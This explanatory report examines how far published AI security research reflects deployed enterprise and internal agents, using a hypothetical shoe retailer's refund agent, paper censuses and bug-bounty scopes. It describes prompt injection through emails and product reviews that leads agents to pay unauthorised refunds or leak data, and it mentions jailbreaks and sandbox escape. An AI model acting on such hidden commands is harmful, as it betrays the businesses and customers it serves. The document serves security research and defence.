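# The gap between the AI systems researchers can study and the systems in use

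## What is in use and what outsiders can reach

AI safety and security researchers look for ways AI systems fail. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a poison, or an assistant might give one customer another customer's address. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in an email or web page, and the model that reads the text treats the command as an instruction. Published findings about such failures come from systems the researchers could access.

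Much of the AI in use is harder for outsiders to reach. Businesses set up AI agents privately, on their own data, and AI companies run some systems only for their own staff. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, counted 7.2 billion tasks that its AI agents and features handled in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The figure is the company's own and includes simpler features as well as agents, but it gives an idea of how much work AI does inside other firms' accounts. If someone who runs such an agent reads that attacks on a test agent succeeded 40% of the time, they have to decide whether that result applies to their own.

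### The layers of a deployed system

A model is the trained network that produces text or actions. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it take several actions towards a goal with limited human input. The deployed system is the model and scaffold as one organisation uses them, including its data, its settings and the people who check the output.

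A hypothetical shoe retailer wants software to answer customers' messages. It rents a platform from a software vendor, picks a model from the vendor's menu, writes some instructions and connects its order records. It lets the agent pay refunds of up to £50, and staff approve anything larger. A customer writes that her boots came in the wrong size and she wants her £90 back. The scaffold sorts the message under "returns", looks up the order, and puts the order details and the retailer's instructions into a prepared text for the model, which produces a request to refund £90. A filter compares the request with the £50 limit and queues the case for staff to review.

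Real products look much like this. Salesforce publishes a blueprint for a customer-service agent with instructions, a set of permitted actions, guardrails that check proposed actions, templates filled with live customer data, and a queue that sends cases the agent cannot resolve to human staff.

| Layer | In the retailer's agent | Who can change it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model | The AI company that trained it; the vendor and the retailer choose among models | Its answers, through the AI company's paid programming interface (API) |
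| Scaffold | Software that sorts messages, fills templates and filters output | The vendor | Documentation, and whatever a trial account shows |
| Tools and data | The refund function, order records, help articles | The retailer | Fragments that surface in replies |
| Customer settings | Written instructions, the £50 limit | The retailer | Guesses from the agent's behaviour |
| Human checks | Staff who approve larger refunds | The retailer | Almost nothing |

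No single party can see the whole system. The retailer cannot inspect the model, and the vendor does not know how carefully the retailer's staff read the queue. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in a real agent builder, HubSpot's Breeze, where neither the platform nor the business user can fully see the other's part.

The model is the easiest layer for an outsider to reach, but identifying which model is running still takes some care. Salesforce's customer documentation, *Supported Models*, lists dozens of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A business that doesn't choose one gets a "managed mix of trusted models", of which the documentation names only GPT-4o. After a model's shutdown date, Salesforce sends requests for it to a replacement, so the model under an agent can change without anyone at the retailer changing a setting. The documentation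 gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the model behind one standard option, but further down it lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the models whose requests now go to a replacement, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer could reasonably be unsure which of the two answers the messages.

One agent can also use several models. Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* gives the example of an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, except for the part that handles reservations, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the company's templates sort incoming messages with EinsteinHyperClassifier, a model Salesforce developed. Researchers can test the Claude and Gemini models without using Salesforce. The classifier is not in Salesforce's table of supported models, so they would probably have to build an agent on the platform to observe it.

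Human checks on agents vary between businesses. Salesforce advises customers to always give a service agent a way to hand over to a person, but in one of its training exercises the learner builds an agent without one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Some of the interviewed teams also gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could write a bug report for an engineer but not alter the live system. Someone who tests the same model with full write access and no human checks is testing a rather different system.

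Vendors divide the layers differently. Microsoft gives its customers three: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and people's use of it. The customer's share of the security work depends on what it buys, and is smallest for a finished product such as Copilot. This division helps customers understand their security duties. The finer division in the table is better for judging research, because a researcher may well have access only to the model.

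### Open or closed, and for whom

A system is open if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the agent's code, and closed if people can use it only through the vendor's service. Systems also differ in who uses them. Anyone can sign up for a consumer product. An enterprise agent runs on an organisation's own data and processes. Internal deployment means use only inside the AI company that developed the system.

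Whether a system is "open" or "enterprise" does not determine whether researchers can study it. ChatGPT is closed, but anyone with an account can test it. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had taken an open model, trained it further for maintaining infrastructure, and run it on the company's own hardware. An outsider can download the original model but cannot access the version in use.

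The retailer's agent is a closed enterprise agent, but it runs on a model that anyone can test through an API. This seems to be a common arrangement. Seventeen of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams used closed models, mostly well-known ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Private systems therefore largely use models that researchers can buy access to. There is much less overlap above the model layer, where 17 of the 20 teams had written their scaffold in-house instead of using a published framework.

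When a business uses a model through the API, it may not get much of the scaffolding or many of the guardrails in the developer's own app, as Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The business is then responsible for safety, and they found little to no published research on how well businesses handle it. A result from the ChatGPT app may therefore make the retailer's agent look safer than it is, while a result from the API alone leaves out any protection the vendor and the retailer have added.

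Outsiders also lack production data, the records companies hold of what real users asked a system and what it did. Anthropic had built a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. As Strauss and colleagues note, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that used the API, so it would not have included the shoe retailer's customers.

When a company deploys an AI system internally, even the model may be out of outside researchers' reach. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal systems that run with fewer safeguards than their public counterparts, including "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. Such systems can also have permissions that no customer gets, such as permission to start training another model. The public can use Anthropic's coding agent,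 Claude Code, but Anthropic can also connect it to the company's private code and infrastructure. Testing the public product reveals something about the parts both versions share, but very little about what the agent could do with those connections. Public products also leave traces in user reports and press coverage, whereas Kwon and Casper argue that internal ones leave none unless the company chooses to disclose something. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) ranks internally deployed systems as the least transparent to AI researchers.

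An agent described as "internal" may still run on a model that outsiders can use. In Pan and colleagues' survey, an organisation's own employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Most of the agents for employees are presumably ordinary enterprise agents. An insurer's tool for its clerks, for example, is internal to the insurer, but the insurer rents the model, and a researcher can rent the same one.

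### Who gets into the sample

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a prompt injection can make a retailer's service agent pay a refund it shouldn't. Her target population, the deployed systems she wants to draw a conclusion about, is every service agent that retailers run. Her sampling frame is the set of systems she could in practice have chosen to study. No retailer will lend her a live agent, so the frame consists of agents she can download and agents she can build in a vendor's trial account. She builds ten agents and makes 100 attempts, 40 of which end in a refund.

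Selection bias is error that arises because the systems studied differ from the target population in ways that affect the result. A different colour of chat window would not bias her result. But her agents pay refunds without asking anyone, so if most retailers send large refunds to staff, 40% is too high. It could also be too low. Her agents hold only a few made-up orders, whereas a real one may read incoming email and strangers' product reviews, and work from instructions that six employees have edited over two years, all of which gives an attacker more to work with. She cannot tell from her sample which effect is larger, and testing more agents from the same trial account would make her estimate more precise without removing the bias.

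External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for systems and settings other than those tested. It can differ between findings in the same study. The finding that a model sometimes follows commands hidden in text it reads probably carries over, at least in part, to any agent built on that model. The finding that 40 per cent of attempts end in a refund probably does not carry over, because that rate depends on every layer in the table.

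Pan and colleagues' own study faced this difficulty. They started with teams in their professional network and expanded from there, and they distributed the survey through events, an online course and social media. Teams took part if company policy let them. Pan and colleagues say that this biases who took part, and they ask readers not to treat the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Companies with the strictest secrecy rules are presumably under-represented. Businesses like the shoe retailer probably are too, because the interviewees were machine-learning and software engineers, and a business that fills in a template on a vendor's platform may not employ any. "Seventeen of 20" is good evidence that serious engineering teams often choose closed models, but weak evidence about shops.

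### The question, and how to work through it

Readers of any published finding can then ask at which layer the research leaves out systems in use, and whether those systems would give different results if somebody tested them.

The evidence from production agents is mixed on whether hidden systems are worse than those researchers can study. Short runs and read-only access should limit the damage an attack can do. But 69% of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential data, and the interviewed teams said they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. For internal deployment, the lighter safeguards and wider permissions suggest higher stakes, though an AI company also has more control over who uses the system.

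Someone at the shoe retailer who has read the 40% figure would do best to take things in this order:

1. Write down which system the conclusion is for, and which layer the finding is about. A claim about a model needs less checking than a claim about refunds.
2. Establish what the study tested at each layer, down to the model version and whether a human approved anything, and how far other research has examined systems like the retailer's.
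3. Find out why such systems are missing. The vendor's programme for reporting flaws may exclude them, or a contract or the law may stand in the way. An absence of reported flaws means little if nobody had permission to look.
4. Read what the AI company and the vendor disclose about the layers that the study did not cover.
5. Look for results from people who had inside access, and for tests that put closed and open systems side by side.
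6. Estimate how far the finding carries over, and in which direction it is likely to be off. Formulas exist for this, if the data are good enough to feed them.
7. If the resulting range is too wide to act on, get better evidence. The retailer can start with its own agent, whose settings, logs and refund queue it can see and the researcher cannot.

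## Counting which systems research examines

The shoe retailer wants to know how much researchers have already studied agents like its own. A proper answer would require a census of published papers that records what kind of system each one tested and compares the results with what people actually use. No such census seems to exist. Several groups have counted related things, such as the subjects papers discuss or the models they use. Whether their figures show that research neglects enterprise agents depends on how each group counted.

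### How a census would work

The choice of papers can determine much of the result. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, searched four databases for work on the security of AI agents and kept 116 of 1,634 records. Work from before 2025 that had not appeared at a leading venue needed at least 20 citations to be included. The search also left out most talks at hacker conferences, vendors' security advisories and reports by red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), and Chu acknowledges that the rules tilt the collection against industry work. This may do little harm in a survey of ideas, but it could greatly distort a census of enterprise agents, because a security company that breaks into a customer-service agent may well announce it in a talk or a blog post and never write a paper.

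Chu also included 26 recent papers that had too few citations to qualify, because they covered under-studied areas. In a census, that rule would make those areas look better studied than they are. A census-taker would do better to choose the venues and dates in advance, sample papers from them at random, and count industry reports separately.

Then someone has to code the papers, which means reading each one and filling in the same form about it. The form might look like this for the previous section's hypothetical refund study:

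| Entry on the form | Refund study | What the entry separates |
|---|---|---|
| Layers tested | Model, scaffold and tools, with made-up orders and no human checks | Tests of a model from tests of a whole agent |
| System and version | The vendor's agent builder, with the model's name and date | Current models from retired ones |
| Means of access | Trial account | Systems anyone can reach from those that need permission |
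| Intended users | Businesses | Enterprise agents from consumer products |
| Who configured it | The researcher | A laboratory build from an agent that some company runs |
| Target population | All retailers' service agents | Conclusions that match the test from conclusions that go beyond it |

For the retailer, the most important entry is probably who configured the system. The refund study examines an enterprise product but not an enterprise agent in use. A form that offered only "open" and "closed" would not record this difference.

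The form also has to record what a paper did with a system, because many papers mention systems they never test. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and noted whether each tested a family of models, used it as a component, or only discussed it. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 237 papers, but only 190 of those tested them.

Coders disagree, so two people should fill in the form independently. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for this. It checked 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences of 2023 and 2024 for nine methodological faults. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen read each paper independently, then discussed their differences and took the hard cases to a larger group. Reviewers could also answer that the text was unclear. Coders in a census would often need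 that option, since 53 of the 72 papers (74%) did not give enough detail to identify the exact model. That detail can matter a great deal, as the same set of attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another.

How many papers would be enough? Suppose the census-taker draws 400 at random and finds that 20 of them, or 5%, tested an enterprise agent. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* among *n* papers is

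$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the square root is about 0.011, so the interval is roughly 3% to 7%. With only 100 papers, it would be from under 1% to over 9%. Halving the width takes four times as many papers. Four hundred papers are enough to distinguish 5% from 15%, but not from 6%.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Suppose the true share is 5% and the coders identify every paper on an enterprise agent, but also wrongly include 3% of the other papers, perhaps because an abstract mentions "enterprise use" when the experiment tests a model on its own. They would then report nearly 8%, which lies outside the interval. Reading more papers would not correct this error, so the time would be better spent making the coding form clearer.

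Finally, the 5% has to be compared with something. Suppose enterprise agents make up 40% of the agent products on sale, 10% of the people who use agents, and 30% of the tasks agents carry out. Their share of research would then be an eighth of their share of products, half their share of users, and a sixth of their share of tasks. In this example, the choice of comparison changes the answer fourfold, which is more than sampling error does, so a census should probably report all three.

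Research does not need to cover systems in proportion to their use. One test of a model can be useful to the owners of every agent that runs on it, and an agent that manages a payroll deserves more scrutiny than one that recommends boots.

### Counting subjects

Strauss and colleagues worked on a larger scale than any of the surveys of agent security. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by searching for keywords, then using a language model to check titles and abstracts.

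They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Papers on these subjects made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', with credit for joint papers split by the number of authors from each institution.

These percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety, so they do not mean that 4% of corporate safety research deals with risky uses. For each subject, Strauss and colleagues also give the proportion of papers that count as safety research, which is 18% for finance and 26% for medicine. Applying those proportions to their table gives roughly 110 safety papers on high-risk subjects, or about a sixth of all the safety papers on the same author-adjusted basis. That total counts some papers twice, but it suggests that safety researchers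 give these subjects rather more attention than the headline figures imply.

The keywords are also imprecise. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that tests the advice a chatbot gives to patients. The search for finance papers looked for "finance" and "financial", so it would include a paper that trains a model to summarise financial news.

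Strauss and colleagues counted papers by topic, not by which systems they tested, and this is the more serious limit for the retailer. A paper on false statements by a model in a laboratory and a paper on false statements by a bank's live chatbot would count in the same way. The refund study might not count at all, because its abstract would be about refunds, retailers and prompt injection, none of which is on the lists.

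Strauss and colleagues also give a closer estimate, that around 15% to 35% of the papers on testing and evaluation deal substantively with AI after its release. "After release" meant records from real use, studies of users, or live monitoring, so some of these papers presumably examined deployed systems. But the estimate appears in a footnote and came from two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7, which searched titles and abstracts. Both left many papers unclassified, and Claude put most of those under "before release" when the researchers prompted it further. The range is best treated as rough evidence that such papers are a minority.

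The eleven institutions in the count include no university outside the United States, no security company and no enterprise vendor apart from the largest technology firms. The period covered also ends before much of the work on agents appeared. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agentic systems, draws on 50 papers, 31 of them from 2025. Strauss and colleagues note that research on agent safety was notably absent from the corporate work.

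### The 12% on agents that use tools

More recently, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) found in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* that tool-augmented agents account for 12% of the literature on agent security. The figure seems to apply directly to the retailer's agent, which needs a tool to pay a refund. Nearly every useful business agent calls tools, so the figure seems to suggest that researchers have ignored almost everything that businesses run.

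The 12% counts only the 10 papers, out of 85, that Hossain and colleagues classified as mainly about tool-augmented agents. They searched six databases, screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by the main type of agent involved. The largest group was 39 papers on systems of several cooperating agents, followed by 25 on agents that retrieve documents. Another 4 were on agents that browse the web. The retailer's agent looks up help articles and pays refunds, so a reviewer could reasonably have placed a study of it under document retrieval.

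Shahriar and colleagues let a paper count under several roles, and their result is very different. Of the 230 papers for which they recorded roles, 169 (73%) involved an agent component that calls tools. The share of papers on cooperating agents also differs between the two reviews, at 46% for Hossain and colleagues and 21% for Shahriar and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from the choice of papers, since Shahriar and colleagues included work that uses agents for cybersecurity as well as work on attacks against agents. But much of the gap between 12% and 73% comes from whether coders could assign a paper more than one role.

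The 12% figure is weak evidence that researchers neglect agents with tools. Hossain and colleagues had a second reviewer code 15 of the papers, and the two reviewers agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time. The paper reports no such check for the type of agent, which is the coding behind the 12% (10 of 85 papers). Even if that coding were perfect and the papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 19%.

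Hossain and colleagues' breakdown of the papers by kind of attack is more useful. Two thirds of the papers study attacks on what an agent reads, while four papers (4.7%) study attacks on what it does, such as misuse of its tools or escape from the restricted environment where it runs code. Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience. Anyone with API access to a model can test malicious inputs, but testing an agent's actions requires a working agent with realistic tools. We would expect this imbalance if the systems available to researchers shape what they study.

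The 4.7% probably understates how much the literature contains about harmful actions, because Hossain and colleagues assigned each vulnerability to the layer where it originates. An email that tricks an agent into paying a refund would count under what the agent reads, even though the damage comes from the payment.

### Are closed systems really missing?

Another reading is that researchers study closed models a great deal, and the gap lies in the products and configurations built around them. This would fit the fact that private agents commonly run on models anyone can pay to use.

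At the model layer, research on agent security does not avoid closed models. Of the 274 papers Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 190 (69%) tested GPT models, 83 tested Claude and 66 tested Gemini. Among the open families, 102 papers tested Llama, 68 tested Qwen and 52 tested DeepSeek. Many papers tested several families, so these counts overlap, but 47 papers tested only GPT.

Research may still over-sample open models. Only three of the 20 production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, whereas 37% of the papers tested Llama. The comparison is loose, since it sets a small group of engineering teams against a large set of papers, but the direction is plausible because open models are cheap to run and researchers can look inside them. Over-sampling matters mainly when researchers extend their conclusions to models they haven't tested, which they often do. Evertz and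 colleagues found that in 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed (47%), researchers extended findings at least partly to models they had not tested, often larger ones. About half of those 72 papers use language models for security tasks such as finding bugs, so the figure describes a wider field than the safety of AI systems.

The count of model families has a similar weakness. In some of the 274 papers, "tested GPT" means that researchers measured how well a GPT agent finds flaws in other software. The label also covers every version of GPT and doesn't distinguish between the API, the ChatGPT app and an agent on a business platform. Some studies examine real products. Shahriar and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack that made a production system leak data without the user clicking anything. But their count doesn't show how many of the 190 papers studied such products.

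*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research concentrates on the risks of the models themselves and that few studies look at the whole agent. The paper does not count the systems tested, so this is an informed opinion from people who have read much of the literature.

The amount of human oversight an agent has is better evidence of the gap. Shahriar and colleagues rated how much authority each paper's central system had, leaving out 53 papers, mostly benchmarks and surveys with no system of their own. Of the 221 papers they rated, 148 (67%) involved a system designed to plan and act from start to finish with little or no human intervention, and only 34 involved one that needs approval at critical points. By contrast, most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran only briefly before a human stepped in.

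The two measures differ, and the 274 papers include attack tools deliberately built to run alone. Still, agents in research seem to have much more freedom than agents at work, so the upward bias from leaving out human checks, as the refund study did, is probably common.

### Twenty-one production systems beside 59 papers

The most direct comparison between research and systems in use concerns defences. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, set 59 papers beside 21 widely used agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, as of April 2026. They sorted the security mechanisms into five categories:

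| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Human approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Labels that mark data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks of each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that practitioners and academics have diverged, but in their counts, written rules have the most papers and two thirds of the production systems use them. This contradicts their abstract, which describes the two categories with no production use as the ones academics study most.

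The counts support a milder version of the claim. Nine papers study limits or approvals, the two most common mechanisms in production, while thirteen study the two mechanisms that no production system offers. The check that matters most to the retailer's refund losses is its queue for large refunds. This is a form of human approval, which only five of the papers study.

There is a similar gap in research on written rules. In four of the production systems' rule mechanisms, ordinary users write the rules in plain language, but none of the 13 papers studies such rules. The papers assume that a developer, an administrator or a security expert writes the rules, or that a language model drafts them for a person to review. The retailer's own staff write its instructions, so research on formal-language rules written by specialists may be a poor guide to how well those instructions work.

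Wang and colleagues left out defences with no human involvement and papers that only present attacks, so their table cannot show how much academic effort goes into full automation. Adding the automated defences might well widen the mismatch. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the papers and systems, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked the results.

The zeros depend on definitions and on public documents. Wang and colleagues took their information about products from documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, and they acknowledge that vendors may use mechanisms that these sources don't describe. They mention that Salesforce labels data inside its platform, but they did not count this because customers cannot see the labels. So "0 of 21" means that they found no system that offers its users such labels, though vendors may still use them internally.

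The comparison also covers how people defend agents, not which agents researchers attack. It supports the view that the gap lies in configurations, but it cannot show what share of papers tested an enterprise agent.

### The attention to OpenClaw

If access decides what researchers study, an open agent with many users should attract a lot of research. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025, is such an agent. People run it on their own computers or in the cloud and instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run programs on the computer and keeps a memory between conversations.

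Within a year, OpenClaw had its own security literature. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) surveys attacks and defences, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) is a practical guide. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) closely analyses 162 Reddit posts and 180 security reports from GitHub, a site where developers share code, selected from more than 25,000 posts and 358 reports. It cites seven earlier security studies of OpenClaw.

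As their method shows, the product is convenient to study because its code is public and many of its users discuss their problems in public. When the retailer's agent misbehaves, the retailer presumably complains to the vendor privately, so no one else sees the complaint.

Openness also affects how dangerous OpenClaw looks. According to *ASTELD* (2026), public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for it within five months of its sudden rise. That number may reflect poor security, but it also reflects how many people were looking for flaws and an open project's need to tell its users to install fixes. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can often repair a flaw without announcing it. The number of advisories is therefore weak evidence that OpenClaw is less safe than an enterprise platform.

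*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by IBM's penetration testers, calls OpenClaw highly representative of current agents because proprietary agents often take ideas or code from open projects. That is a fair reason to study OpenClaw, but it applies to some findings more than others. A weakness in how OpenClaw handles instructions hidden in messages could well exist in the retailer's agent too. But a management port that a user left open on a home computer has no obvious counterpart in an agent that runs on a vendor's platform.

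Nobody seems to have published the ratio of papers that examine OpenClaw to papers that examine a platform such as Salesforce's. That ratio would be useful, but it would be hard to compare with how much each system is used, because the usage figures are in different units. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, while Salesforce counts tasks. Converting installations into tasks would require knowing how much each installation does.

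Limited access is only part of the reason so few papers study agents in use. Of the 50 papers in *Clawed and Dangerous*, 12 propose defences, 11 present attacks and 10 offer benchmarks, while only 3 are audits and 2 deal with running agents in practice. These papers concern open agentic systems, where no vendor prevents researchers from studying how an agent behaves in daily use. Researchers may prefer attacks and benchmarks because they are quicker to produce and easier to publish. If so, giving researchers access to enterprise agents would let them test more products but might not lead to many more studies of agents in use.

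## Reading what vulnerability programmes leave out of scope

Many people who look for flaws in AI products never write a paper. They report what they find through a vulnerability programme, which is the vendor's published channel for such reports. They often do this for money, and a programme that pays is called a bug bounty. Each programme has a scope, the products and kinds of flaw it accepts, which affects what people test. If the shoe retailer's vendor says that nobody has reported a problem with agents like the retailer's, the retailer should check whether anyone had a reason to look.

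### How to read a programme

Suppose a researcher finds that a command hidden in a product review makes an AI service agent pay a refund, and she wants to know whether a vendor would accept her report. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* is a good page for practising how to read scope rules because it is detailed and ends with a dated list of revisions, the latest from April 2026.

A researcher should start with the products covered. Microsoft pays for flaws in its Copilot assistant on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, but only if the researcher tests with a personal account. That condition, which is easy to miss, excludes the Copilot that an employer provides to its staff. Microsoft added it as a clarification in March 2025.

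Most of the kinds of flaw Microsoft pays for are familiar from ordinary web security. It pays up to $30,000 for code injection, but at most $8,000 for either of the two kinds specific to AI, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure". Microsoft doesn't usually pay for offensive or false content, for leaks of the assistant's hidden instructions, or for flaws in applications that users created. The last exclusion could be a problem for our researcher, since a customer built the agent she tested. Microsoft also dropped "model manipulation" from its price list in September 2025, so older articles about the programme may mislead her.

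She also has to prove that the flaw causes harm. It must work on the latest version and be at least moderately severe, and a prompt injection must affect the security of someone other than the attacker. Showing that the review made the agent produce nonsense would not be enough.

The rules on conduct are often in a separate document. Microsoft's are meant to protect customers' data and privacy and keep the service running, and they ask researchers to label their test accounts. The rules would presumably prohibit trying the refund attack on a real shop. Microsoft also requires coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. As a result, the public record lags behind what vendors know.

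### What 264 vendors accept

Few vendors are as explicit as Microsoft. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of the market-research firm Gartner. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of them (36%). About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

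Programmes differ widely between kinds of vendor. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, which businesses use to build and run their own models, 68% had no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public app. That is plausible, but the platforms are also harder for outside researchers to reach, so no one can confirm from the public record that they are safer.

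Piao and colleagues call 103 vendors "restrictive", but only seven of these explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel. Another 115 vendors have a channel but don't mention AI in their policies, so it is hard to know whether they would accept reports about it. The policy for the coding tool Cursor has no AI clause, yet its vendor has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Of the 115, 49 take reports through platforms such as HackerOne, where the submission form may offer a category for AI flaws whether or not the vendor wants such reports.

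In the policies that mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted 140 statements about whether a kind of flaw was in scope. The table lists some of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
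| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Ten policies accept prompt injection and four exclude it, so at most 14 of the 168 mention it. Although these numbers are small, it is fairly clear that vendors accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as who may see which data, and are much more reluctant to accept flaws that affect only what a model says.

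Whether a flaw is in scope can therefore depend on how the researcher describes it. A researcher who reports "I jailbroke the service agent" risks rejection, while nearly any vendor would recognise "I made the agent pay a refund it had no permission to pay" as a breach. This also makes bounty records hard to search, because the same attack may appear under prompt injection in one programme and authorisation in another.

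Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with real-world harm. They took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. They also sorted 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (the abstract gives 260). More than half covered adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), poisoned training data, or copying models. Model theft and adversarial examples accounted for under 10% of the incidents.

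Some of this mismatch comes from the sources, since security conferences select technical papers and reporters are more likely to hear about a racist chatbot than about a stolen model. So the comparison doesn't show that vendors accept the wrong reports. But academic security research and bounty programmes do seem to neglect the same things, so a reader shouldn't treat their agreement as two independent confirmations that a risk is small.

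The policies also came late. Academics published the first attack for copying a model in 2016, but the first vendors to put such attacks explicitly in scope, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The gap for prompt injection looks shorter, partly because Piao and colleagues date a note from the software company Asana to 2020. People only began to use the term "prompt injection" for language models in 2022, so the early part of the timeline may be unreliable.

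### Programmes from their own pages

Some of these policies have since changed. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among the vendors that directed reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a public bounty for safety problems, alongside its existing one for security (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic runs a public bounty for its infrastructure and code. It also runs separate, invitation-only programmes for its safeguards, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025).

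Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover product features that people can misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison of AI developers, lists the AI attacks that Google accepted under this programme. Google has since set up a separate programme for AI, whose scope may differ. *Program Scope* comes from 0DIN, an intermediary that pays for reports of flaws in other companies' products. 0DIN is part of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.

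| Programme | Date and access | Covers | Pays for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot | Public since October 2023; page revised April 2026 | Consumer Copilot, with a personal account | Flaws of moderate severity or worse, $250 to $30,000 | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; content problems; flaws in OpenAI's model |
| Microsoft: Microsoft 365 Copilot | 17 February to 18 March 2026; participants in one hacking event | Copilot in Word, Outlook, Teams and similar, with a work or school account | Important and critical flaws, $250 to $30,000 | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; content problems; user-created agents with an insecure design |
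| Google: abuse programme | Public; rules as of March 2025, AI list as of July 2025 | Services in Google's main bounty | Prompt attacks, extraction of training data, model theft and others | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI: safety bounty | Public since 25 March 2026 | ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browser and similar products | Hijacking of a user's agent that works at least half the time; some other material harms | Jailbreaks; content bypasses with no demonstrable harm |
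| Anthropic: public bounty | Public; undated policy | Infrastructure and code | Security flaws | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |
| Anthropic: safeguards bounty | Invitation only; new round from 22 May 2025 | Filters on Claude Opus 4 | Ways past the filters | Researchers without an invitation |
| 0DIN: applications | Public; as of April 2026 | Eight products, including Cursor, Copilot and Perplexity's Comet browser | Attacks that make a product read, change or run something without permission, $1,000 to $15,000 | Attacks that affect only a model's output, which go to a separate track |

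Anyone can join Microsoft's consumer programme at any time, but the dedicated programme for the workplace product ran for 30 days and paid only people at a particular event. Researchers can still report workplace flaws in other months, and Microsoft reviews every submission and may pay under a different programme. But the difference matters for the retailer because researchers who want to earn money have a much clearer invitation to test the consumer product. More flaws in that product will probably come to light as a result, even if the two are equally secure.

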